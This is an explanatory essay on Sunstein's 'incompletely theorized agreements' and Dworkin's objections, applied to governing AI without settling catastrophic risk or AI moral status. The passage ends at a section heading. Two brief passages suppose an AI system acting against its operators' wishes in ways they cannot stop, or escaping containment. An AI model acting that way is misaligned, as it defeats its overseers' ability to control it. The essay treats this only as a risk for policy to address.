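# Can AI be governed by agreements that leave catastrophic risk and moral status unresolved?

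## What is an agreement that leaves the deep questions open?

Many people think the law should protect endangered species, but for different reasons. Some believe that people have duties to other species, or to nature as a whole. Others worry about the ecosystems that would suffer if a species went extinct, and others hope that chemists will find a medicine in some obscure plant. Legislators can vote to ban the killing of a listed species without saying which of these reasons persuaded them.

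The US legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), gave this as an example of an incompletely theorized agreement, meaning an agreement among people who do not share, or do not state, the deeper theory that would justify it. The idea is older than the term. Sunstein opened his lectures with a passage from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who had noticed that people agree more readily on intermediate principles than on first ones. Sunstein was interested in courts. Judges disagree about liberty, equality and much else, they have many cases and little time, and they have to keep working together. He wanted to explain how they manage to produce law at all, and he thought the explanation might hold outside the courts too.

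The people who make rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are in a similar position. They disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and about whether an AI system could ever matter morally for its own sake. Neither dispute looks likely to end soon, and legislatures are already passing laws on AI. If people on different sides can still agree on rules, AI can be governed before these disputes are settled. Whether the rules are any good depends a great deal on exactly what the parties have agreed on, which Sunstein's distinctions help to identify.

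### Which part the parties leave out

In Sunstein's sense, people theorize a subject completely when they accept both a general theory and the steps that lead from it to a conclusion in a concrete case. Hardly anyone does this for any subject. Agreements differ in which of these parts is missing.

People often agree on a general principle without agreeing on how it applies to particular cases. They can agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, or favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. As Sunstein noted, constitution-writers in Eastern Europe adopted many abstract provisions in this way, and sharp disputes over their meaning followed. American legislators do the same when they create an agency and tell it to make rules that are "feasible" or that leave "a margin of safety". Someone who was not party to the agreement then has to work out what a factory must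 do.

People can also agree on a moderately general principle while leaving open both the theory behind it and how it applies to particular cases. They may agree that government must not discriminate by race without having a large theory of equality or agreeing on whether a prison may separate inmates by race when tensions are severe. Americans who accept that government may restrict speech only if it can show a "clear and present danger" often disagree about why. Some ground the principle in the good consequences of free speech and others in respect for the speaker. They may also disagree about whether a particular speech by a member of the Ku Klux Klan meets the test.

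Sunstein was most interested in agreement on a particular outcome and on low-level reasons for it. His example is a speed limit of 60 miles per hour. People can agree that the limit makes sense and that it applies to a driver called Jones without having much of a theory of criminal punishment. A judge who fines Jones can give the reason that the limit was 60 and Jones was driving faster. Nobody in the courtroom has to decide whether the state punishes people because they deserve it or because punishment deters others.

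People can also agree on a result without giving even those modest reasons. A jury can convict without explaining itself, and its members may each have found a different part of the evidence convincing. This makes agreement easier still, but a result without reasons gives little help with the next case.

"Low-level" is a relative term. A ban on testing cosmetics on rabbits is low-level compared with the principle that people should not be cruel to animals, and that principle is low-level compared with utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. Sunstein admitted that there is no algorithm for telling the levels apart. His working idea was that people can give a low-level reason without claiming to derive it from any particular large theory, and that the reason fits one or more such theories.

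He gave the name conceptual descent to the move that produces such agreements. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the article that grew out of the same work, he described it simply: when people disagree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Two legislators who cannot agree on whether a species has value in itself might ask instead whether to ban the hunting of one kind of crane. If both say yes, they stop there. If the case turns out to depend on the abstract question after all, they climb back up, but only as far as they need to. (The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that the need to climb arises far more often than Sunstein allowed.)

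Moving from general principles to particular cases does not always lead to agreement. People who agree that murder is wrong, for example, still disagree about abortion. Whether people agree on the principles or on the particulars has to be checked for each subject.

### Sentencing without a theory of punishment

The US Sentencing Commission is a well-documented example. Congress created it through the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 to write guidelines for federal judges. Congress wanted similar offenders to receive similar sentences, and sentences to rise with the severity of the crime. To decide how many months each crime should carry, the commissioners seemed to need a theory of what punishment is for.

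They did not have one, and their advisers were split. One camp argued for "just deserts", the principle that a sentence should match the offender's culpability and the harm done. The other argued for crime control, the principle that a sentence should do whatever best prevents future crime, by deterring others or locking up the offender. Each camp urged the U.S. Sentencing Commission to put its own principle first. The Commission declined to choose, explaining in its *2001 Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2001) that either philosophy would give the same or similar results in most cases, so the choice was unnecessary in practice.

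To learn how judges had been sentencing offenders, the Commission analysed data from 10,000 presentence investigations, the reports that probation officers prepare on an offender before the judge decides, along with criminal statutes and the parole authorities' guidelines and statistics. It identified which distinctions had made a real difference to sentences and used them as its starting point.

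Each camp had its own reason to accept this. Believers in desert disagreed among themselves about exactly what punishment a given crime deserved. Stephen Breyer, a member of the Commission who later joined the Supreme Court, suggested in a passage Sunstein quotes that people test this by ranking all crimes by how much punishment they merit, asking their friends to do the same, and seeing whether the lists match. Believers in crime control lacked the data to show which sentence would prevent the most crime. Since neither camp could use its theory to set specific sentences, both could see some sense in distinctions that judges and legislators had drawn over many years.

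The agreement had limits, which appeared where the Commission departed from average past sentences. It found that judges had punished economic crime more lightly than other conduct that seemed equivalent, and it treated this as an inconsistency to correct. The guidelines also had to reflect the higher mandatory minimum sentences in a drug law Congress passed in 1986. On these points the commissioners could not rely on past practice, and somebody had to judge what the right sentence was. The claim that the two philosophies usually coincide is also weaker than it looks, because the Commission's explanation gave no figures to support it. And an average of past sentences is hardly neutral, because it carries forward any error that most judges shared.

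Still, the commissioners finished their guidelines, which they could not have done if they had waited for a theory of punishment. They could start from thousands of earlier decisions, an advantage that the makers of AI rules mostly lack.

### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948. Of the 58 member states, 48 voted in favour and none against. The 48 included countries with very different religions and political systems, which plainly did not share a theory of where rights come from. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, told an often-repeated story about a meeting where someone was surprised that champions of violently opposed ideologies had been able to draw up a common list of rights. They replied that they agreed about the rights, provided no one asked them why.

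Maritain told the story in his introduction to a 1949 book from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The book grew out of a survey in which UNESCO asked thinkers around the world about the philosophical basis of human rights. Many later writers, including Sunstein, have treated the survey as part of how the Declaration came about. The anthropologist Mark Goodale recounts in *Letters to the Contrary* that he first heard of the survey when a political theorist told him that a UNESCO "Philosophers' Committee" had proved human rights to be present in all the world's cultures. After tracing the claim to a 2001 book by the legal scholar Mary Ann Glendon, whose main source was the UNESCO volume itself, Goodale went to the archives.

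UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 questionnaires in the spring of 1947 and received about sixty replies, as Goodale reports in the UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). A committee of experts met in Paris that summer and sent its conclusions to the UN Commission on Human Rights, which was drafting the Declaration under Eleanor Roosevelt. Most of the commission's members had apparently never heard of the survey. They discussed the report in a closed session in December 1947, with some confusion and even anger, and voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to distribute it to member states or use it in the drafting.

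Not everyone UNESCO approached agreed about the rights, either. The British critic Herbert Read replied that it was futile to discuss human rights until someone found a cure for sadism and aggressiveness. Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, refused to answer formally and wrote that the time for general resolutions about liberty had passed. Goodale also found that many intellectuals of the period, especially on the left, considered the rights of man an outdated eighteenth-century idea. He thinks it implausible that the survey showed human rights to be universal.

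So Maritain's remark describes a kind of agreement well, but it is poor evidence of how the Declaration came about. The Declaration is still an example of such an agreement because governments with incompatible philosophies voted for the same text. The UN Charter had set a precedent in 1945 by declaring "faith in fundamental human rights" without giving a basis for it.

The Declaration also mixes concrete and abstract provisions. Its ban on slavery and the slave trade is fairly specific, and a government that permits slave markets has clearly broken it. Its right to life is abstract. The text doesn't mention the death penalty, and states that voted for the Declaration went on executing people.

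### Consensus, compromise and vague wording

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996) that a real international agreement on human rights would be something like an "overlapping consensus". He took the term from John Rawls, who argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that a society can be stable and just even when its citizens hold different religions and moral philosophies, because they can affirm the same political principles for reasons found in their own doctrines. A devout citizen may support freedom of conscience because forced belief is worthless to God, and an unbeliever may support it because people should run their own lives. In Taylor's version, whole civilizations would agree on norms of conduct, and each would justify them from its own background.

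Sunstein called his idea of incompletely theorized agreement related to Rawls's but "far from the same". Both are meant to bring about stability and agreement among people whose wider views differ. The main difference is that Rawls hoped people who disagree on particulars could agree on abstract principles of justice and use those for political purposes, while Sunstein was more interested in people who disagree on principles but can agree on individual cases. He did not deny that people can also agree in the way Rawls described. Another difference is that Rawls's citizens have doctrines and find support for the shared principles in them, while a party to Sunstein's kind of agreement may have no doctrine at all, or may find the whole theoretical argument confusing or annoying.

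In a compromise, each side gives up part of what it wanted. If one group wants a speed limit of 50 and another wants 70, both lose something by settling on 60. An agreement to protect the crane is different, because those who value the crane for its own sake and those who value it for the sake of the marsh lose nothing as long as it survives. The two arrangements often occur together, but they tend to fail for different reasons. A compromise is in danger when one side grows strong enough to demand more, while the agreement on the crane is in danger when the reasons behind it no longer support the same decision, as with a species that no ecosystem needs and no chemist wants. The Sentencing Commission had reason to avoid a form of compromise in which each member secures a heavier sentence for the crime he or she finds worst, because enough of these trades would raise every sentence.

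Vague wording is harder to distinguish from an incompletely theorized agreement, since Sunstein treats words like "feasible" as one way of reaching such an agreement. A speed limit of 60 leaves its justification open but specifies exactly what drivers must do. An instruction to drive "reasonably" leaves the conduct open as well, so people can agree to it while expecting opposite things, and they may not find out until somebody tries to enforce it.

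### The two open questions about AI

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Beating a dog wrongs the dog itself, while smashing a parked car wrongs the car's owner. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status. Many say it is the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, while others say it is having goals of one's own, the ability to reason, or relationships with others. All of these criteria are hard to apply to AI. The capacity to feel is perhaps the hardest, because there is no accepted theory of which physical systems have experiences. Some theorists think the right kind of information processing would be enough, whatever the hardware, and others think only a living body can feel anything. A chatbot's own statements are weak evidence, because its developers trained it on human writing full of people describing their feelings,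 and it could produce a convincing complaint of pain whether or not it felt any. Moral status is separate from legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights or duties in law. Companies have legal personality, for example, but few people would say they matter morally for their own sake.

Catastrophic risk means the chance of very large harm from AI, from mass casualties up to human extinction. People worry that someone will use AI to build a weapon, that an AI system will act against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop, or that a failure will spread through systems on which many lives depend. Estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. A forecast of a disaster that kills thousands by 2100, for example, should be higher than a forecast of extinction by 2035. Estimates of the same risk also differ because forecasters have no past AI catastrophes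 to count, as insurers count car crashes, and must reason through a chain of uncertain steps. Suppose that catastrophe requires that developers build a sufficiently powerful system, that they lose control of it, and that nobody manages to contain it. Someone who gives each step a 50 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 12.5 percent, while someone who gives each step a 10 percent chance arrives at 0.1 percent. These answers differ by a factor of 125, and there are no earlier cases to show which is closer.

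Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a question about future events, so experience may narrow the disagreement, though perhaps too late to be useful. People may still disagree about whether an AI system has moral status even after engineers understand everything about how it works, because they would still dispute which of those facts matter. Parties can therefore reasonably plan to return to the question of catastrophe as evidence comes in, but they may have to live much longer with an agreement that sets moral status aside.

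### A test for any text

Sunstein's distinctions suggest asking whether the parties to a law, pledge or declaration about AI have settled a particular rule or only an abstraction. For example, one official may be convinced that advanced AI will escape human control, and another that this is science fiction. If a rule says a company must report certain listed kinds of accident to a regulator within thirty days, both officials can look at the company's records and agree on whether it complied, without discussing their views of the future. If they instead agree that AI should be developed "responsibly", they may agree only on the word, because the first may think it means stopping and the second that it means carrying on with a little more testing.

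The line between particular rules and abstract principles is not sharp. A particular rule usually contains some abstract term, and a rule about "serious" accidents is only as definite as the list or the authority that determines which accidents are serious. An abstract principle also has some value, since people may later build on it. But there is reason to expect diplomats to settle for abstractions more often than judges do. Judges have to say who wins, so their agreement must be specific enough to decide the case. The governments behind the international declarations on AI had no case to decide and could agree on a principle alone.

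## Is it better to agree on rules than to settle the theory first?

Sunstein observed that judges reach agreements of this kind, and he thought they should usually aim for them. In his view, a judge who has a large theory of liberty or equality should normally keep it out of her decisions. Ronald Dworkin, perhaps the most influential legal philosopher of the period, thought this was bad advice. Both men were writing about courts, but they were arguing about how far anyone can answer a hard practical question without settling a deeper one.

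### Sunstein's reasons for stopping early

His most basic reason is that a divided group might otherwise decide nothing. If five of the nine justices on the US Supreme Court had to share a theory of free speech before they could rule on a protester's leaflet, the protester might never get a ruling, and the police could go on arresting people in the meantime. Judges can usually find a majority if they need to agree only on this leaflet and some modest reason for allowing it.

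Sunstein also thought that people show respect by leaving one another's deepest commitments alone as far as they can. A judge can rule that an employer must let a worker take Saturdays off without saying whether God requires it. Among friends, it is often more respectful to argue about beliefs than to avoid them, but a litigant did not come to court to discuss her religion, and she can't leave if the judge starts to.

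People who lose a case on narrow grounds also lose less. In Sunstein's phrase, they "lose a decision but not the world". Suppose a town fines some demonstrators for using loudspeakers at midnight. If the judge upholds the fine because of the hour and the noise, the demonstrators can come back at noon. But if the judge's reason is that public order matters more than free speech, they have probably lost their next case too, and a public official has told them their political philosophy is wrong.

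Law that rests on modest reasons can change more easily as facts and values change. In 1873 the Supreme Court let Illinois refuse Myra Bradwell a licence to practise law. Five justices gave a limited reason, that the right to practise law did not come with US citizenship. Three others agreed with the result but explained it by saying that a woman's destiny was to be a wife and mother. If the Court as a whole had adopted that theory, it would have counted against women in every later case about work or property. (Bradwell lost either way, of course, and the modest reason did her no more good than the grand one.)

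Sunstein's remaining reasons are practical. Judges have little time and few of them trained as philosophers, so a judge who builds a theory of equality may well build a bad one. Judges also have to work with precedents. A judge with a complete theory will find that many past decisions don't fit it and will have to discard or twist them, which upsets people who have relied on them. A judge without such a theory can take those decisions as given and reason from them. This argument from precedent counts for less in a supreme court, which can overrule its own decisions.

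### Narrow and shallow decisions

These ideas grew into minimalism, the view that decision-makers should decide no more than they must and give no deeper reasons than they must. In *The Supreme Court 1995 Term Foreword*, Sunstein (1996) distinguished narrow decisions, which settle the case at hand and leave similar cases for later, from shallow decisions, which rest on reasons people can accept without taking a side in foundational debates. Sunstein explained in *Testing Minimalism* (2005) that minimalists would rather live with some uncertainty than risk settling a difficult issue too early.

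A decision can be narrow without being shallow, or vice versa. In *One Case at a Time*, Sunstein classified well-known Supreme Court cases by both breadth and depth. The legal scholar Jeffrey Rosen reviewed the book in "The Age of Mixed Results" (*The New Republic*, 1999).

| | Shallow reasons | Deep reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ruling | *Romer v. Evans* (1996): the Court struck down a Colorado amendment against gay rights, without clearly explaining why or what it thought of other discrimination against gay people | *United States v. Virginia* (1996): the Court ended male-only admission at one military college because the Constitution forbids gender stereotyping, and did not rule on other single-sex schools |
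| Wide ruling | *Roe v. Wade* (1973): the Court struck down most restrictions on abortion, for reasons that Sunstein found hard to make out | *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954): the Court declared racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional |

An incompletely theorized agreement on a rule leaves the theory behind it unsettled, but the rule can still cover a very wide range of cases. A speed limit of 60, for example, applies to every driver on the road.

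Sunstein weighed two kinds of cost to determine when a court should be minimalist. Decision costs are the time, money and effort people spend reaching decisions. Error costs are the harm from wrong decisions, which depends on how many there are and how serious they are. The best approach has the lowest total cost.

Whether a court should rule narrowly depends partly on how often the question will come up again. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges would spend $50,000 working out a wide rule. Each later case would then cost $7,000: $1,000 for lawyers and judges to apply the rule, and an average of $6,000 for the mistakes it produces. A narrow decision would cost $10,000, but each later case would cost $8,000: $5,000 for lawyers and judges, because more is left to argue about, and $3,000 for mistakes, because judges who look closely at each case make fewer of them. With ten later cases,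 the narrow approach is cheaper, at $90,000 against $120,000. The two approaches break even at forty cases, and with a hundred, the wide rule is cheaper, at $750,000 against $810,000.

Whether to agree on rules first also depends on how bad a mistake would be. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), a case Sunstein analyzed this way, the Supreme Court ruled that Black Americans could not be US citizens and that Congress could not keep slavery out of the western territories. The justices could have ruled more narrowly, as Samuel Nelson, one of the majority, did in an opinion that decided only that Missouri law governed whether Dred Scott was free. The broad ruling did far more damage than Nelson's would have, and it took a civil war and constitutional amendments to undo it.

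However, this method works only when people agree on what counts as a mistake. Nearly everyone now agrees that *Dred Scott* was a mistake, but people disagree about which abortion rulings are mistakes, so nobody can estimate the error costs without choosing a side. Weighing costs therefore cannot show, by itself, that a court should avoid a deep moral question.

### Dworkin's defence of theory

Dworkin made his case in a lecture, *In Praise of Theory* (1997). One of his examples was a woman injured by a drug that several companies had made, who could not show whose pills she had taken. He asked whether she could sue them all and make each pay according to its share of the market.

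Suppose one of several companies injured a woman, but she can't prove which. A lawyer who looks only at the nearest precedents will find that people normally have to prove who injured them. But the woman's lawyer may say that the law of accidents exists to place the costs of a business on those who profit from it, so all the companies should pay. The companies will answer that nobody should pay for harm that someone else may have caused. The judge then can't decide the case without asking what the law of accidents is for. Dworkin called this move from a particular question to more general principles justificatory ascent.

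Dworkin did not think every case requires a judge to turn to theory. In most cases, the judge can simply apply the settled rule. He imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited time and ability, who could work out a complete theory, metaphysics included, before hearing his first case. Ordinary judges start from the case in front of them and turn to more general theory only when a problem requires it. Like Sunstein, Dworkin did not want ordinary judges to settle the theory first, but he objected to the idea that they should decide in advance never to turn to it.

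He compared the judge to an engineer, who can build bridges for years without thinking about fundamental physics but cannot know in advance when a problem will force her to rethink it. Something like this happened with the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State. Its designers treated wind as a steady sideways push, as engineers then generally did. In November 1940, a wind of about 40 miles per hour set the deck twisting until it fell into the water. Bridge engineers then had to learn some aerodynamics, and one who had resolved never to look beyond the usual formulas would have gone on building such bridges.

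Dworkin also attacked Sunstein's alternative to theory, which relied heavily on analogies between new cases and decided ones. He replied that analogy without theory is blind. Burning a flag resembles both making a speech and lighting a bonfire in the street, and a judge can't tell which resemblance matters without some idea of why the law protects speech.

Sunstein accepted that an analogy needs a principle behind it, but he thought judges could find a modest one by comparing cases. One example is that the state may not punish an otherwise lawful act because of its political message. People who value free speech for its consequences and people who value it out of respect for the speaker can both accept that principle. Dworkin was right that analogy needs some theory, but he did not show that it always needs a lot, and a modest principle is probably enough in many cases.

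### Judging, coordinating and explaining

The most helpful part of the lecture for thinking about agreements is its distinction between three of a judge's tasks: making up her own mind about the case, coordinating with the colleagues whose votes she needs, and explaining the decision to the public.

Dworkin accepted incomplete theory when judges coordinate or explain their decisions. Judges with different philosophies can sign the same opinion, and the opinion need not include everything its author thought. But he rejected incomplete theory when a judge is making up her own mind, because she then has nobody to accommodate. If the right answer depends on a deeper question and she ignores it, she can be right only by luck.

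Most of Sunstein's reasons for leaving theory unsettled are about coordinating and explaining decisions. A divided court needs to reach decisions, citizens owe each other respect, and losers should be able to try again. These are good reasons for judges to be careful about what they sign and publish, but not for a judge to stop thinking about theory privately. Only her limited time and ability bear on that. Dworkin could answer that they limit how far she can develop a theory but don't show that she should refuse to start. Sunstein could reply that an amateur philosopher with the power to strike down laws is dangerous. Both points seem true, and how much weight each deserves depends on the judge.

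The legal scholar Michael Dorf, in *Dworkin, Determinacy and the War on Terror* (2013), thought that Dworkin and others had missed Sunstein's main point, which was that people often cannot agree on thick reasons, not that thin ones are better. People will go on disagreeing about basic moral questions, a fact Dorf described with the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's phrase "the circumstances of politics". Dworkin's imaginary judge, Hercules, decides alone and has no one to persuade, but real institutions have to work out who decides what, and by which procedure. Dorf complained that Dworkin had very little to say about that.

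This is a fair complaint about Dworkin's philosophy as a whole, but it doesn't answer his argument about judging, because he had already granted that judges may coordinate without a shared theory. Dworkin and Dorf were mostly discussing different tasks. Dorf's task, getting people to agree, is more pressing for governing AI, since many people have to accept a law or treaty together. But each of them first has to decide what to support, which raises Dworkin's question again. A legislator who votes for an AI law alongside colleagues who hold other theories still has to judge whether the law is right.

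### Abortion as a test

Can a judge decide whether a state may ban abortion without asking whether a fetus is a person? Dworkin thought not.

The justices in *Roe* tried to decide the case without settling the theory first. Texas had banned abortion except to save the woman's life, and the majority wrote that they did not need to resolve the difficult question of when life begins. But they still had to decide who counts as a person under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deprive "any person" of life without due process of law. They held that "person" in this amendment does not include the unborn, and admitted that if it did, the argument for a right to abortion would collapse.

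According to The Nation's *Sunstein's Law*, Sunstein thinks the Court should have struck down the Texas law on an extremely narrow ground, such as that Texas could not force a woman to continue a pregnancy that resulted from rape. The Court could have left every other case for later.

That would have been a much smaller decision, but it isn't clear that it would have avoided the question. If a fetus has the same right to life as a newborn, the father's crime does not take that right away, just as it would not take away a two-year-old's. Judges who rule for the woman need a reason to think either that the fetus lacks this right or that the right does not settle the matter.

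Judges also cannot avoid the question of fetal personhood by leaving abortion to the states. When the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, the majority said they took no view on whether a fetus has the rights that people have after birth. But if a fetus were a person under the Constitution, a state could hardly leave doctors free to kill it while protecting everyone else from homicide. The Court can let each state choose only by assuming that the Constitution does not already give the fetus that protection. Dworkin made much the same point in the early 1990s.

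One argument does leave the fetus's status open. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *A Defense of Abortion* (1971) that even if a fetus is a person, it does not follow that a woman must let it use her body. Sunstein developed a legal version in the early 1990s. He noted that American law does not make a father give up a kidney to save his child, while a ban on abortion imposes a burden of that kind on women alone, so the ban raises a question of sex equality. A judge who accepts this can strike down the ban without deciding what a fetus is. But she then has to decide whether ending a pregnancy is more like killing or more like declining to help, and what equality between the sexes requires. These are deep questions too, and people on opposite sides of the abortion dispute also tend to disagree about them.

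Abortion is hard to settle this way partly because the question is so deep, but also because opposite answers about the fetus usually lead to opposite rules, which leaves the parties no more specific rule to agree on. People's reasons for protecting the crane are just as deep, but they all support the same rule. The parties to the abortion dispute can still agree on related matters. Someone who thinks a fetus is a person and someone who doesn't can both support better prenatal care and a law against forcing a woman to have an abortion. A legislature could pass both without settling what a fetus is, though it would still have to decide whether to permit abortion.

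### A presumption against theory

In *Legal Reasoning and Political Conflict* (1996), Sunstein defended a presumption against judges using high-level theory, but not a ban. A judge may need a larger theory to decide a case at all, or may be confident that a particular theory is right, and judges have sometimes improved the law by adopting one.

Dworkin replied that this left little disagreement, because on his account, too, judges turn to more general theory only when they have a reason to. If Sunstein allowed them to do so whenever the case required it, he was recommending what Dworkin already had, with a warning to be careful. Sunstein's wording was even softer later, at the end of *One Case at a Time*, which Rosen quotes as describing his view as having the character of "a presumption, or perhaps of a mood, and not of a rule".

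Dworkin was mostly right about this, but some disagreement remains over what counts as a sufficient reason to turn to more general theory. Suppose all the judges on a court agree, each for a modest reason, that the drug companies should pay. Then someone points out that their reasons conflict with a principle that courts follow in a distant branch of law. Dworkin would want the judges to face the conflict, because he thought a government should treat everyone under one coherent set of principles. Sunstein was content with local consistency, and would usually let the judges decide the case and leave the conflict for later. His approach will produce more contradictions in the law, and probably also more law, since the judges will get through more cases.

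### What minimal decisions leave behind

Dworkin cited the political theorist Alexander Kaufman, who in 1996 had questioned whether incompletely theorized agreement was a plausible ideal for legal reasoning at all. Other critics were concerned less with philosophy than with the people who live under minimal decisions. They complained mainly that such decisions leave people uncertain about the law and can leave an injustice in place.

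Rosen thought that *Brown* could just as easily count as narrow and shallow, and on that reading, which differs from Sunstein's, it is a good example of uncertainty. The justices ruled on schools but not on buses or parks, and did not explain very clearly why segregation was wrong. Over the following years, lower courts and legislatures split over public swimming pools and golf courses, and the Supreme Court struck down each kind of segregation in turn, in brief decisions that gave no reasons. *Brown* had also emphasised the feeling of inferiority that segregation produced in Black children. In 1963 a Southern judge held a trial on the soundness of the psychologist Kenneth Clark's studies of those feelings, in which he showed children black and white dolls. If the Court had instead held that racial segregation by the state creates a caste system, that judge would have had less basis for such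 a trial.

It is hard to know whether a deeper opinion would have changed much, since segregationists might have resisted any opinion. Rosen himself mentions the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg, who argued in *The Hollow Hope* that *Brown* did little for desegregation until the civil rights movement changed politics in the 1960s. Rosen also points out that Sunstein had no data on whether citizens and legislators respond differently to shallow and deep decisions, and neither did his critics.

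Voting districts are a clearer case. From 1993 on, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor cast deciding votes against several districts that states had drawn on the basis of race, while insisting that others like them were lawful. She did not say how to tell them apart. According to Rosen, legislators redrawing their maps after the 1990 census had to guess what she would accept, which gave her more power over them than a clear rule would have. They also could not really agree with her decision for their own reasons, because they did not know what it would require of them next time.

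Sunstein had foreseen some of this, writing that a court that saves itself trouble may "export" decision costs to litigants and later judges, and that minimalism may be a mistake where people need to plan. Rosen answered that people need to plan in nearly every case the Supreme Court takes, since it mostly chooses questions on which lower courts already disagree. Sunstein moved closer to his critics in *Problems with Minimalism* (2006), which looked back on O'Connor's career. He wrote that narrow rulings often place heavy burdens on others and may produce more errors, and that a general preference for them was no more defensible than a general preference for rules. He now thought that not even a presumption could settle the choice between narrow and wide rulings.

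That is a large concession, but it concerns narrow rulings. A shallow ruling can still be clear and cover many cases. For example, drivers can plan around a speed limit even if it has no theory behind it.

The legal scholar Neal Katyal proposed nearly the opposite combination. In a 1998 article that Rosen discusses, he suggested that judges write narrow but deep opinions, which decide only the case before them but add nonbinding advice. For instance, when President Clinton claimed immunity from a private lawsuit while in office, the Court could have rejected the claim, acknowledged that the question was close, and told Congress that it could grant presidents immunity by statute. Legislators would then know the judges' thinking without having to follow it. Sunstein again worried that judges might theorize badly. But nonbinding advice does less harm when it is wrong, so Katyal's plan seems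 a reasonable answer when the judges can agree on the advice.

The charge that minimalism leaves injustice in place is harder to answer. After *Brown*, Justice Felix Frankfurter urged his colleagues to avoid cases about laws against interracial marriage because he expected fierce resistance in the South. The Court did not strike those laws down until *Loving v. Virginia* in 1967, and until then interracial couples could face prison for marrying. Rosen saw no convincing evidence that the resistance would have been much worse if the Court had ruled five years earlier.

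Sunstein gave similar advice about same-sex marriage in *One Case at a Time*. He thought judges should hold back from striking down the bans even if they believed them unconstitutional, because a ruling might provoke violence and weaken the movement against discrimination. Later events gave him some support. After the highest court in Massachusetts ruled for same-sex marriage in 2003, voters in thirteen other states amended their constitutions the next year to ban it. But public opinion then shifted quickly in favor of same-sex marriage, and the Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans in 2015. Judging whether waiting was wise requires weighing the backlash against what couples lost in those years, which in turn requires a view on whether the bans wronged them.

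Whether judges should wait may also depend on what they are waiting for. When the Supreme Court declined in 1997 to recognise a general right to assisted suicide, Justice David Souter wanted more evidence, especially from the Netherlands, on whether doctors could keep to a limited right or would slide into ending lives without consent. It was sensible to wait for that evidence, but as Rosen noted, it bears on how strong the state's reasons for a ban are and does little to show whether the right exists. Similarly, waiting may help answer the open question about AI's catastrophic risk, but probably not the one about its moral status.

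### From judges to legislators, regulators and diplomats

Sunstein's arguments depend partly on the position of judges in a democracy. Americans don't elect federal judges and can't easily remove them. He thought that large theories of rights belonged mainly in democratic politics, where citizens can argue about them and vote out the people who get them wrong. So his advice doesn't automatically apply to the people who make rules for AI.

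The argument from the weakness of unelected judges doesn't apply to legislators, who have every right to adopt a large theory and write it into law. They also have less need to respect precedent, since they can repeal earlier laws, and they can hold hearings for years to study a subject. But they disagree at least as much as judges do, and they still have to find majorities. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom cited a suggestion that members of Congress kept expanding old-age insurance for opposite reasons. Liberals wanted a stronger federal welfare system, and conservatives hoped to reduce union demands for private pensions. Lindblom thought that government officials mostly make policy this way, by small changes that people with different aims can accept. *Jurisprudence of Uncertainty* (Bybee 2001) later applied his idea to courts, describing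 O'Connor's narrow rulings as an example of Lindblom's method.

But legislators cannot easily be narrow, because a statute covers everyone of a certain kind from now on, whereas a court decides a dispute that has already happened. They can make a law partly narrow by covering only a few companies or setting an expiry date. It is much easier for them to be shallow, agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it, as in the vote to protect endangered species.

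Regulators are in some ways more like judges. Voters don't choose them, and they have only the powers a legislature gives them, so they have the same reason to avoid deciding large moral questions for everyone else. They usually know more about their subject than judges do and can revise a rule sooner than a legislature can. But American regulators have to explain their rules, and courts can strike down a rule that has no reasonable explanation. The explanation can leave out the philosophy as long as it gives the kind of low-level reason that Sunstein wanted from judges.

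*Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1999) describes how people and institutions avoid weighing every case afresh. They adopt a rule, delegate to someone else, or take a small step and see what happens. Rules take a lot of work to write but little to apply, while delegation passes the work to someone else. A detailed rule for AI could be out of date before a regulator has applied it often enough to justify the effort of writing it, which is a reason to take small steps. But small steps are a poor method when a single mistake could be very large and impossible to reverse.

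Diplomats most need agreements that don't depend on a shared theory. A judge who loses a vote still has to accept the result, whereas a government that dislikes a treaty can usually refuse to sign. Governments that reject each other's political systems also have obvious reasons to leave those systems out of the text. But treaties are slow to amend, so diplomats can't assume, as Sunstein did for courts, that a modest agreement will adjust as facts change. They have to include review meetings and deadlines in the treaty itself.

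The consolation that losers "lose a decision but not the world" is less convincing outside the courts, because it assumes that the losers will get another chance and can come back to argue. A legislator who believes that advanced AI could kill everyone may think that losing one vote literally means losing the world, and will take little comfort in tactful wording. If some AI systems do have moral status, they currently cannot appeal decisions that go against them.

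Negotiators can settle for an abstraction more easily than judges can, but it may do little to constrain them. Dorf discusses the legal scholar Joseph Margulies, who argued that Americans in every period have sincerely professed liberty, equality and justice while supporting repression that later Americans thought plainly violated those ideals. The lawyer David Cole, reviewing Margulies's book, thought the shared language had more often helped to produce progress. Even if Cole is right, Americans had courts and elections in which to fight over what the words required. When the Supreme Court issues a vague ruling, lower courts have to apply it, and the Supreme Court can correct their mistakes. Under most international declarations, each government interprets the words for itself, and no court has the authority to decide between conflicting interpretations.

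## What happened to earlier agreements that left a moral or political question open?

Legislators and diplomats have sometimes agreed on specific rules without settling the underlying moral or political question. British law lets scientists keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for up to 14 days, although people in Britain have never agreed on the moral status of embryos. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica and many others reject those claims, but they all follow the same treaty there. A British committee can question ministers about how their policies affect crabs, although nobody has proved that crabs feel anything. All three arrangements are still in force. They may have lasted because they were designed well, or only because they have required little sacrifice so far.

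### Fourteen days for an embryo

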